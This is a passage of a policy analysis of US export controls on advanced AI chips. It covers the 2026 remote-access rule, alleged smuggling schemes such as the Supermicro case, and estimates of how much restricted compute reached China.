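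The license therefore covers the chip, but whether one is required depends on who will use the chip and how much of the data center they will have. The provision on later changes is the closest to a license for use, because an operator abroad that owns its machines outright may still need the US government's permission to take on a large Chinese customer years after the sale.

BIS wrote that it wants to stop companies in countries of concern from training advanced models on American chips, but the rule does not license training runs. It measures the capacity available to a customer, so 12 million TPP counts the same whether the customer uses it for a day or a year. A developer below the threshold may train any model for as long as it likes. The requirement applies above the threshold even if the customer is only running a customer-service chatbot.

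Section 744.24 also does not cover renting chips that stay in the United States, such as those in a Texas data center, because it applies when someone exports a chip or reexports or transfers it abroad. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would at least have given the government information about foreign customers of American cloud companies. The Remote Access Security Act would go further and could cover chips in the United States, because its definition requires a foreign user to be working from a distance, not the chip to have left the country.

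### Who wrote it, and how fast

BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". BIS staff must now interpret terms that others drafted and decide on the applications.

*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The government issued it as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before public comment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, and that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip the usual notice. Companies have until January 19, 2027, to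 comment on the 132-page rule, and Morrison Foerster suggests that they address the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

As in 2022, the lack of advance notice left buyers less time to stock up. It also meant that operators first saw the threshold three days before they had to comply with it.

### The dispute over earlier deals

BIS used the rule to set terms for the future and to make claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls those claims "significant but contestable".

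For 17 years, operators could point to a BIS opinion that providing computing over a network was not subject to the EAR. If BIS now holds that some of their projects needed a license, the owners could face penalties for deals they believed were lawful, and lenders and secondhand buyers would have to worry about the chips' history. The government might have a good case if, for example, a Chinese company secretly controlled the data center and the headquarters rule applied from the start. Its case would be much weaker against an independent owner that only rented to a Chinese customer.

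BIS had been more lenient in May 2026, when its guidance on the headquarters rule let data centers keep using the chips they already had. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that data centers might have received some of these chips without a valid license.

### Can BIS enforce it?

Smugglers have to move chips across a border, where customs officers may inspect the shipment, but renting a chip abroad leaves no trace at the border. An export control officer who visits a data center can count the racks, but would need billing records or usage logs to learn who was using them, and even those might show only a shell company in Singapore. BIS also has a reason to return to the same data center whenever its customers change.

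*Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) raises doubts about the bureau's capacity and the choice of countries. *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* (Washington Trade & Tariff Letter) reports objections from both parties to proposed cuts to the bureau's budget.

BIS has some advantages here that it lacks against smugglers. A data center large enough to matter is hard to hide, and its owner usually wants to buy more chips. Threatening to cut off an owner's supply may therefore work even if inspectors rarely visit. The threat is less of a deterrent to an owner that plans to rent out its current chips until they wear out and then close.

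### What the market did

Sellers went further than the rule required. Stan (2026), citing CNBC, reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that some told cloud companies they would supply no chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese customers. Nvidia's own earlier limit was half of a customer's chips, and the law allows up to 12 million TPP. A seller can't easily monitor its customer's tenants and risks a violation if it ignores warning signs, so a complete refusal is the safest policy. Such refusals help the bureau enforce the rule, but they also shut out Chinese companies whose small rentals are legal.

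The five-country requirement had immediate effects. Nanos and colleagues cite a report by the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks suspended loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud companies' AI business delayed or canceled since the rule. That figure includes both lost sales and postponed ones, some of which may go ahead once BIS grants licenses.

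Much of the hardware is going to other users. Thousands of B300s came up for sale after November 19, many originally meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, and Asian operators began courting American customers. The rental price of a B300 fell about 7 percent in a month, though that month began before the rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese labs may train their models at home and use foreign data centers mainly to run them, which they can do in smaller pieces.

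## The Supermicro case and other smuggling prosecutions

Chinese companies that want restricted chips in their own buildings can apply to buy licensed ones or turn to smugglers. On March 19, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three people linked to Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. They allege that the three used a front customer in Southeast Asia to send servers to China without a license. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) calls the case by far the most significant crackdown on chip smuggling since the controls began. One defendant has pleaded guilty. No court has convicted the other two, so the account of their conduct below is an allegation.

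### What prosecutors allege

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro, sat on its board and ran business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the alleged route:

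1. Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers from Supermicro. False documents presented Company-1 as the end user.
2. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan, then on to Company-1.
3. Company-1 used a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes.
4. The boxes went to buyers in China, whom brokers had found in advance.

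The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips. At the time, most genuine companies in Southeast Asia could buy these without a US license, but buyers in China needed one. Whether BIS would review a sale therefore depended on the end user named in the paperwork. If the seller knew the servers were going to China, the sale was illegal from the start, regardless of who was named.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. In its release, the Justice Department alleges that "massive quantities" reached China, but it gives a figure for only one period, from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth did. News reports often give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled, which is more than the release supports. In another smuggling case, prosecutors described an order of 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $280,000 each. At that price, $510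 million would buy about 1,800 servers, or 14,500 chips if each server held eight. Newer servers cost more, so the real number of chips may be closer to 10,000.

Those weeks ended around May 15, 2025, when the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement was due to start applying to large sales to most of Southeast Asia. Bloomberg's unnamed sources identify Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company involved in Thailand's national AI program, and trade records show its server imports rising steeply in April and May. The rule had given buyers four months' notice, and Company-1 seems to have used that time to stock up.

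The same sources named the Chinese internet company Alibaba as one of several final customers. Alibaba denied any involvement and said it had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers. US authorities have not publicly accused Alibaba or OBON of wrongdoing.

### Holds, audits and dummy servers

Supermicro's compliance staff noticed Company-1 early. Company-1 brought Supermicro nearly $100 million in revenue in the quarter ending June 2024 and was at one point its 11th most profitable customer. In October 2024, the compliance staff audited Company-1 and paused shipments. They paused shipments again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold, and the largest known shipments to China followed within weeks.

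Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get such holds removed. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases meant to show that Company-1 had enough data center space for everything it was buying.

For another audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled Company-1's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas of servers that were already in China. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* reports from the indictment that Sun sent photos and videos of the replicas to one of the auditors, who was elsewhere enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

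Several days after that visit, BIS asked for a hold on all shipments to Company-1. It is unclear what first alerted the bureau. Supermicro's own reviews had not stopped the sales. In 2024, after the company's outside auditor resigned, a board inquiry examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion. Gerut (2026) notes in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme* that the alleged scheme was under way at the time.

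In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer came to inspect the servers that Company-1 had supposedly kept. Before the visit, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers, moved them to boxes and some of the dummies from August, and packed the dummies as new. Surveillance cameras filmed them. BIS had stopped the company's supply about four months earlier, so the visit did not uncover the scheme, though it may have provided some of the best evidence.

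A visit of this kind mostly checks boxes and labels, which are easy to copy. An officer who had a few randomly chosen servers switched on, or who asked for electricity bills, would be harder to fool. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,800 of them would need roughly 18 megawatts, before cooling. A buyer could forge a lease for floor space it doesn't have, but the local power company would know whether the electricity had been used. New servers kept in a warehouse draw no power, but few honest buyers would leave hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of them in their boxes for months.

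### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, to smuggle goods, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment also accuses him of lying to the Commerce Department officer during the December inspection. Because a conspiracy needs at least two people, the plea strongly supports the claim that a scheme existed, but it does not establish that Liaw or Chang took part.

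Liaw has pleaded not guilty. He faces up to 20 years in prison on the most serious count, and the court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027. The Justice Department called Chang a fugitive in March 2026, but Bloomberg reported in May that he too had pleaded not guilty.

Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which describes itself as a victim. In August 2026, it announced that a second board inquiry had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged smuggling. It also said it had dismissed some sales, technical support and business development staff for breaking company rules. Gerut points out that the announcement did not mention a federal grand jury's demand for documents in June. That demand suggests that prosecutors are still investigating.

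### The pattern in other cases

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, a small California technology company. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026), in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, accuses him of using false paperwork and third countries to get more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The alleged conduct took place in 2023 and 2024, ending about two years before the arrest. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies in ten months of 2024. Shipping companies carry servers for other people, so one that pays this much for them is probably buying for someone else.

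The Florida case of November 2025 was far smaller. Prosecutors charged four people with exporting Nvidia chips through a Tampa company called Janford Realtor, which had never dealt in real estate. They alleged that 400 A100s reached China and that agents stopped two later shipments, of H100s and H200s.

In a Texas case announced the next month, straw purchasers bought Nvidia chips, claiming the chips were for use in the United States or in countries that needed no license, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

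| US case | First sale | Alleged false claim | Alleged route to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Supermicro to Company-1 | Company-1 will use the servers | Taiwan, then Southeast Asia |
| California | Suppliers to EarthMade | Permitted buyers abroad will use them | Malaysia and Singapore |
| Florida | A US supplier to Janford Realtor | The chips are not going to China | Malaysia and Thailand |
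| Texas | Suppliers to straw purchasers | US or other permitted customers will use them | US warehouses, under a false brand |

All four schemes allegedly began with a sale that looked lawful and relied on a false end user or destination. Three also used an intermediary country where the chips could be sent without a license. None required forging a license or getting a restricted shipment past officials who were expecting one.

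In the California, Florida and Texas cases, the first buyer was in the United States and needed no license until it shipped the chips abroad. By then it controlled the goods and the paperwork. A domestic license to possess large numbers of chips would at least have put these buyers on a register, so officials could later have asked them where the chips were. It would not have covered Company-1, which was abroad.

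The charges against smugglers differ by country. In Taiwan, sending chips on to China is not itself a crime, as Zafar (2026) explains in *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices*, so prosecutors have to rely on offenses such as forgery. In August 2026, they indicted nine people, reportedly including a senior Nvidia manager and two Supermicro employees based in Taiwan. Slashdot's *Nvidia Senior Manager Linked To Supermicro Scheme Smuggling AI Servers To China* (2026) repeats an Ars Technica report that those indicted allegedly helped forge documents to cover up illegal exports of AI servers. Tom's Hardware's *Nine indicted by Taiwan over illegal export of Nvidia B300 GPUs* identifies the chips as B300s, which are newer than those in the US indictment.

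US officials suspect Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the Nvidia scandal, but their suspicion is weaker evidence than an indictment. The scandal is a reason to doubt how carefully Nvidia vetted Megaspeed, but it is not evidence that any chips went to China.

### Why the system missed it

Nobody applied for a license to fill an order from Company-1, so the 90-day review by four departments never began. BIS could find the problem only by noticing a suspicious pattern of trade, getting a tip or visiting the buyer.

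BIS has few people to check on exports abroad. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal year 2025 to cover all dual-use exports, not just chips. The alleged smugglers in the Supermicro case moved servers worth more than two and a half times that amount in three weeks that spring. The bureau had only about a dozen positions for export control officers abroad, and a single officer reportedly covered Southeast Asia. Even with help from other embassy staff, one officer can't visit many warehouses across that region, let alone return to them.

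More officers would help, but the Supermicro case shows the limits of relying on visits alone. The company's auditors and a federal officer had access to Company-1's sites but no way to tell a working server from a replica without the buyer's cooperation.

The export system therefore relies heavily on sellers, who know their customers better than BIS does but have weak incentives. Under the 2018 act, BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. If a server maker earned $10 million in gross profit on an illegal $100 million order, the fine could reach $200 million. Even a 5 percent chance of paying it in full would cancel out the expected gain.

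The threat of prosecution should deter a seller who knows that the servers are going to China, but it does much less to deter one who doesn't ask. If a permitted buyer deceives the seller and ships the servers onward, the buyer has broken the law and the seller may not have. A seller who asks careful questions can lose the order, and the answers may give it the knowledge that makes further sales illegal. The EAR's provision on willful avoidance is meant to counter this incentive not to ask, but prosecutors then have to prove that the seller deliberately avoided finding out.

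Incentives also differ within a company. Supermicro's compliance team stopped shipments to Company-1 at least twice. The people accused of getting them restarted worked in sales and business development, and one of them was on the board. A legal duty to investigate customers does little good if staff who benefit from a sale can overrule the compliance team.

Nvidia sells chips to server makers, which deal with the final buyer. It told Bloomberg that its checks had led to the prosecution of would-be smugglers, including those in a scheme through Thailand that agents stopped before the chips arrived. But Bloomberg also reported that two of Nvidia's official partners in Singapore had drawn government scrutiny over alleged trade violations, and that the Chinese parent of a third had acquired Supermicro servers with banned chips.

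Nvidia can control its server makers. It stopped their shipments to Southeast Asia about a week after the November 2026 rule took effect, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Nvidia could have used the same power earlier to require proof that a large customer's servers were running, though it would have risked losing business to less demanding rivals.

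The last weakness is that Chinese law does not forbid companies to receive chips that left another country without a US license. The Chinese parent company in Bloomberg's report had disclosed its purchase to the authorities in Beijing, which it probably would not have done if the purchase were a crime there. Beijing limits chip imports to help its own chipmakers, not to enforce US law. US prosecutors can charge Chinese buyers but can't expect China to extradite them, so they mainly prosecute brokers, sellers and exporters who live in the United States or travel there.

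Demand gives people a strong reason to risk smuggling AI servers. Chen (2026), in *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further*, describes Chinese buyers as willing to pay almost any price for them. If prosecutors remove one broker, those buyers still have the same money to spend.

### Arrests after delivery

Supporters of the controls can find some encouragement in these cases. Prosecutors charged a co-founder and sitting director of a large American company, not only couriers, and obtained a guilty plea from the man accused of arranging the deception. The prospect of 20 years in prison may deter executives more than a corporate fine would. By Bloomberg's count, the US government brought five chip diversion cases between August 2025 and March 2026. The cases also seem to have changed how companies behave, since Nvidia reportedly tightened its checks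 on servers after the Supermicro investigations.

So far, neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant in the New York case, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Policy changes can also weaken a prosecution. Hours after the Justice Department announced the Texas charges in December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China. Prosecutors replied that nobody had a license at the time of the alleged exports. That answer is legally sound, but they must now persuade a jury that it was a serious crime to send China a chip that the President has since agreed to let Nvidia sell there. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* reports that the judge postponed the trial without setting a new date.

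Enforcement came late, which is the more troubling fact for anyone who wants to license compute. The alleged Supermicro scheme began around October 2023. BIS stopped shipments to Company-1 in August 2025, the indictment followed seven months later, and Liaw's trial will start more than three years after the scheme allegedly started. The criminal process does not recover the servers. The spring 2025 shipments probably contained at least 10,000 chips. That many H100s could train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about two months at realistic speeds, so a buyer who started training promptly could have finished before BIS imposed its hold.

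The prosecuted cases can't show how much smuggling goes undetected, and they overrepresent people who left evidence within reach of American investigators. But they show that billions of dollars' worth of restricted servers could go to a single suspicious customer before the government intervened. Late arrests still help if the policy is meant to limit China's total computing power, because they make the next shipment riskier and more expensive, but they help much less if the policy must prevent even one forbidden training run.

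## How much compute leaked, and whether the controls still worked

*Diversion and resale* (April 2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI, gives the most detailed estimate of how much compute smugglers moved, including what investigators missed. Its central estimate is that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the compute in China, 3 percent of the world's, and about as much as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

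The number of chips is smaller, about 466,000, because many were newer and more powerful than the H100. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) compares a total of roughly this size to one or two of the most advanced AI supercomputers of early 2026.

Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each point and combined the two estimates.

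### Chips that went missing

On the supply side, Epoch listed twelve alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The smallest involves a college student with six A100s. The two largest, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents on the list.

Epoch then lowered its estimate for two reasons. Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, so it assumed the reports were about 80 percent accurate. Some diverted chips may also never have reached China. For Supermicro, Epoch assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers got there. For Megaspeed, where the evidence is weaker, it assumed that between none and all of the 50,000 missing chips did.

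The remaining adjustment, for undetected smuggling, matters most. Epoch's central assumption is that 25 percent of smuggling is detected. It based this figure partly on research into tax evasion, where authorities detect about a quarter, and corporate fraud, where they detect about a third. Epoch considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a chip smuggler can use invoices to find earlier shipments.

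A rough version of the calculation uses the middle of each range:

(141,000 × 0.75 + 111,000 × 0.5 + 30,000) × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

The first two terms cover the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, and the 30,000 covers the other ten. Epoch ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each uncertain number at random and got a median of about 530,000 from this side, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

Almost all of that spread comes from uncertainty about the detection rate. The rough calculation gives 1.5 million if 10 percent of smuggling is detected and 190,000 if 80 percent is. Epoch uses a range of 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, and an analogy with tax evasion can't narrow the range much.

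### Chips for sale

To estimate smuggling from the buyers' end, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It took the method from Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who had estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips in 2024.

The inputs to Epoch's estimate come mostly from newspapers. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and talked to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores and talked to 11, one of which described an order for 2,000 chips. Sellers could talk fairly freely because selling these chips is not a crime in China. From this reporting, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allowed for larger sellers between April and July 2025, when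 the US government was blocking the H20. The Financial Times had reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion in chips in those months, and that one seller alone handled almost $400 million.

Some Chinese companies presumably arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch assumed that these sellers handle about 82 percent of the trade. It scaled up its estimate accordingly, to 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

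The two results are reasonably close, which is encouraging. Epoch averaged them, giving more weight to the first, and got a range narrower than either. The narrower range is justified only to the extent that the two methods' errors are independent. Both methods rely heavily on the same few newspapers, and five cases appear on both of Epoch's lists, so the range should probably be somewhat wider.

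### The missing 50,000

The Megaspeed entry has become harder to interpret since April. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, and Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them when it audited the company. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, without giving a number. But two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

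If all 50,000 chips are in Southeast Asia, the rough calculation above falls from 610,000 to about 430,000. The estimate from the sellers' side does not change.

By contrast, two people who know a former Megaspeed executive told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, according to Grunewald. That is more than all twelve of Epoch's cases combined, though nobody outside knows how many of the chips are also counted in those cases.

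### Customs records

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on prosecutors or sellers' boasts. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz also wrote Epoch's April estimate, so only the data are independent of it.

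Smuggling would explain the difference well. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025, so a smuggler has good reason to deceive Malaysian customs and much less reason to deceive Chinese customs. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes a seized shipment declared as "electric components" for shipment to another Asian country. Servers declared that way would be missing from Malaysia's server exports but could still appear in China's server imports.

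At the prices in Epoch's cases, the $3.2 billion gap would have bought roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. That fits well with Epoch's central estimate, since Malaysia was one smuggling route among several. The bottom of Epoch's range looks unlikely, because Malaysia alone would then account for about half of all smuggled compute. But customs records from two countries never match exactly, and the gap may include some ordinary servers.

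Nanos and colleagues of SemiAnalysis found that China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping there. Much of this gap arises because China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it was shipped to. China therefore counts a Taiwanese server that arrives through Malaysia as an import from Taiwan, whether it was legally resold or smuggled.

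The prices are better evidence, because servers in the Malaysian and Indonesian trade averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is typical of AI servers and far above the price of ordinary ones. SemiAnalysis counts at least about $11 billion of such trade in 2026. If all of it was smuggled AI hardware, it would have brought in more than 600,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case, nearly as many as Epoch estimates were smuggled in the previous two years combined. Some of it may have been legal, since Nvidia was also shipping licensed H200s that year.

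### Gigawatts and university contracts

SemiAnalysis's best-known figure appears in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote there in November that "more than 1.5GW" of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China, not counting the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. They didn't say what period this covered or how many chips it represented. The figure comes from a model of chip production and deliveries that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't easily check it.

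One can roughly convert the power figure into a number of chips. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case need more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch estimates that they contain 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. Fifteen times as much power would mean up to 1.2 million chips, or 2.1 million H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives "up to 1.5 million" chips, which would be right if each chip used a kilowatt.

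SemiAnalysis's figure is about three times Epoch's. This is presumably in part because Epoch's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and the trade data suggest that a great many chips arrived in 2026. If another 600,000 H100-equivalents arrived that year, Epoch's total would rise to nearly 1.3 million, and SemiAnalysis's figure would be less than twice as large.

In a September report, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found far smaller amounts. It identified 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also identified 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought in about six months, usually as part of much larger contracts and from companies without the usual credentials. Most of these buyers have ties to the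 government and the defense industry.

C4ADS counted only chips that documents named explicitly, and it says its totals almost certainly understate the problem. These totals can't confirm or refute an estimate in the hundreds of thousands. But unlike customs totals, the university contracts show who bought the chips, and some of those buyers are the kind the controls were written to stop.

Evidence about the largest users is more ambiguous. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers detected signs of Blackwell chips in Chinese models, but a developer could have rented those chips legally abroad. Grunewald describes more specific evidence in Chinese financing documents, which indicate that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, rents banned Nvidia servers inside China from a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary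 of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Compute in China and compute China can use

Epoch's 660,000 excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, written soon after the Supermicro indictment, includes them and arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
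| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggled chips make up 16 percent of the compute that Chinese companies can use and 25 percent of the compute in China. Epoch's share is higher, at about a third, because it estimated more smuggled compute. It assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each of which provides much more compute than an H100, while ChinaTalk assumed fewer Blackwells.

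The table probably understates the legal imports. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100-equivalents even though they are good at running models. The table may also overstate the compute from Chinese chips, because ChinaTalk used their advertised speeds and doubts that they always reach them.

ChinaTalk calls the rented compute "the mother of all uncertainties". It estimated the amount by adding up known projects, the largest of which is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Malaysia, and scaling up the total by a guess at how much it had missed. It also asked the four biggest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, but none would answer. A companion estimate, based on how much compute China's models seem to need, also came out near 2.8 million. ChinaTalk still claims accuracy only to within a factor of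 ten.

The article says Chinese companies probably can't use the rented chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This seems doubtful, because the heavy traffic in a training run is between chips in the same building, and a developer in Beijing can wait a fraction of a second for a progress report from Malaysia. A commenter on the article made the same objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle. Companies clearly find the rented chips worth having. Semafor's *ByteDance sidesteps US restrictions to buy Nvidia chips* (2026) repeats a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance was using Blackwells through a company based in Malaysia.

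Rented and smuggled compute together make up slightly more than half of ChinaTalk's total. Grunewald, writing in November 2026, puts them at almost half. If either estimate is roughly right, these two channels roughly doubled the compute available to Chinese companies. In defending rentals, Patel and colleagues stress that the United States can monitor rented chips and cut off access to them, but can do neither with smuggled chips. It began cutting off access to rented chips in November 2026.

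### What the controls held back

Despite this leakage, China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China made itself. It also estimates that a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data center, in Tennessee.

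The controls caused only part of that difference, because American companies also had more money to spend on chips and started spending earlier. The prices that Chinese buyers pay are more direct evidence that the controls restrict supply. Epoch found that smuggled chips could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which buyers wouldn't pay if they could easily get the chips elsewhere. They also get less for their money, because Nvidia won't repair a smuggled cluster. In 2026, however, part of the markup was due to Beijing's limits on legal imports.

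The controls on chipmaking equipment and memory have probably had the greatest effect. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so the comparison in compute is:

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

Huawei's most powerful chip of 2026 has about half the processing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory, and about a third depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or had smuggled in. Epoch expects that if Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

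That makes smuggled parts a second leak, which the 660,000 figure doesn't count. But Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply it in 2028, the company would still make only 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia, because its chips would be much weaker.

The controls also gave Huawei customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* notes that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, at least on paper, because Nvidia's legal sales stopped. Opponents of the controls had warned of this. On present numbers, though, the market Huawei now leads is still very short of chips.

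### A lag of three months

China seems barely behind, judging by its best models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model whose weights anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

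China's three-month lag reflects both the controls and everything that weakens them. Critics can fairly ask what the controls achieved if China is that close with a fraction of the compute, but the lag alone doesn't show that the controls failed. Chinese companies trained their models partly on rented chips, smuggled chips, and chips they had bought legally, including A800s, H800s and H20s. The newer licensed sales have added little so far. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November 2026. Without renting and smuggling, Chinese developers would have had about half as much compute, and nobody knows how far behind they would have been.

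Developers can also learn from American models through distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch, and chip controls do nothing to stop it. A company that relies on distillation can stay close behind with few chips, but it needs a stronger model to learn from. A short lag is therefore weak evidence that Chinese labs could have reached the same point alone.

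Benchmarks also measure only how well a model performs, not how many copies a company can run, how many customers it can serve, or how many experiments its researchers can try, all of which depend on compute. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Lower prices and a different market explain some of that gap, and a shortage of chips to serve customers probably does too. Semafor reports that Chinese executives say the restrictions are stifling AI development.

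The most useful evidence may come from Moonshot. The Business Times reported in November 2026, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all the Nvidia chips it rents abroad. The sources are unnamed, and a company facing new restrictions has some reason to exaggerate the damage. Still, Moonshot is the developer closest to the American frontier, and it apparently regards access to these chips as the main limit on its pace.

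Suppose each new Moonshot model comes out three months behind the best American one, and American progress is steady. Just before its replacement arrived, the company's best model would be nine months behind if Moonshot released one every six months, and fifteen months behind if it released one every twelve. If the rule on renting holds, it should be clear in 2027 whether this is roughly right.

### Slowing a rival and stopping everyone

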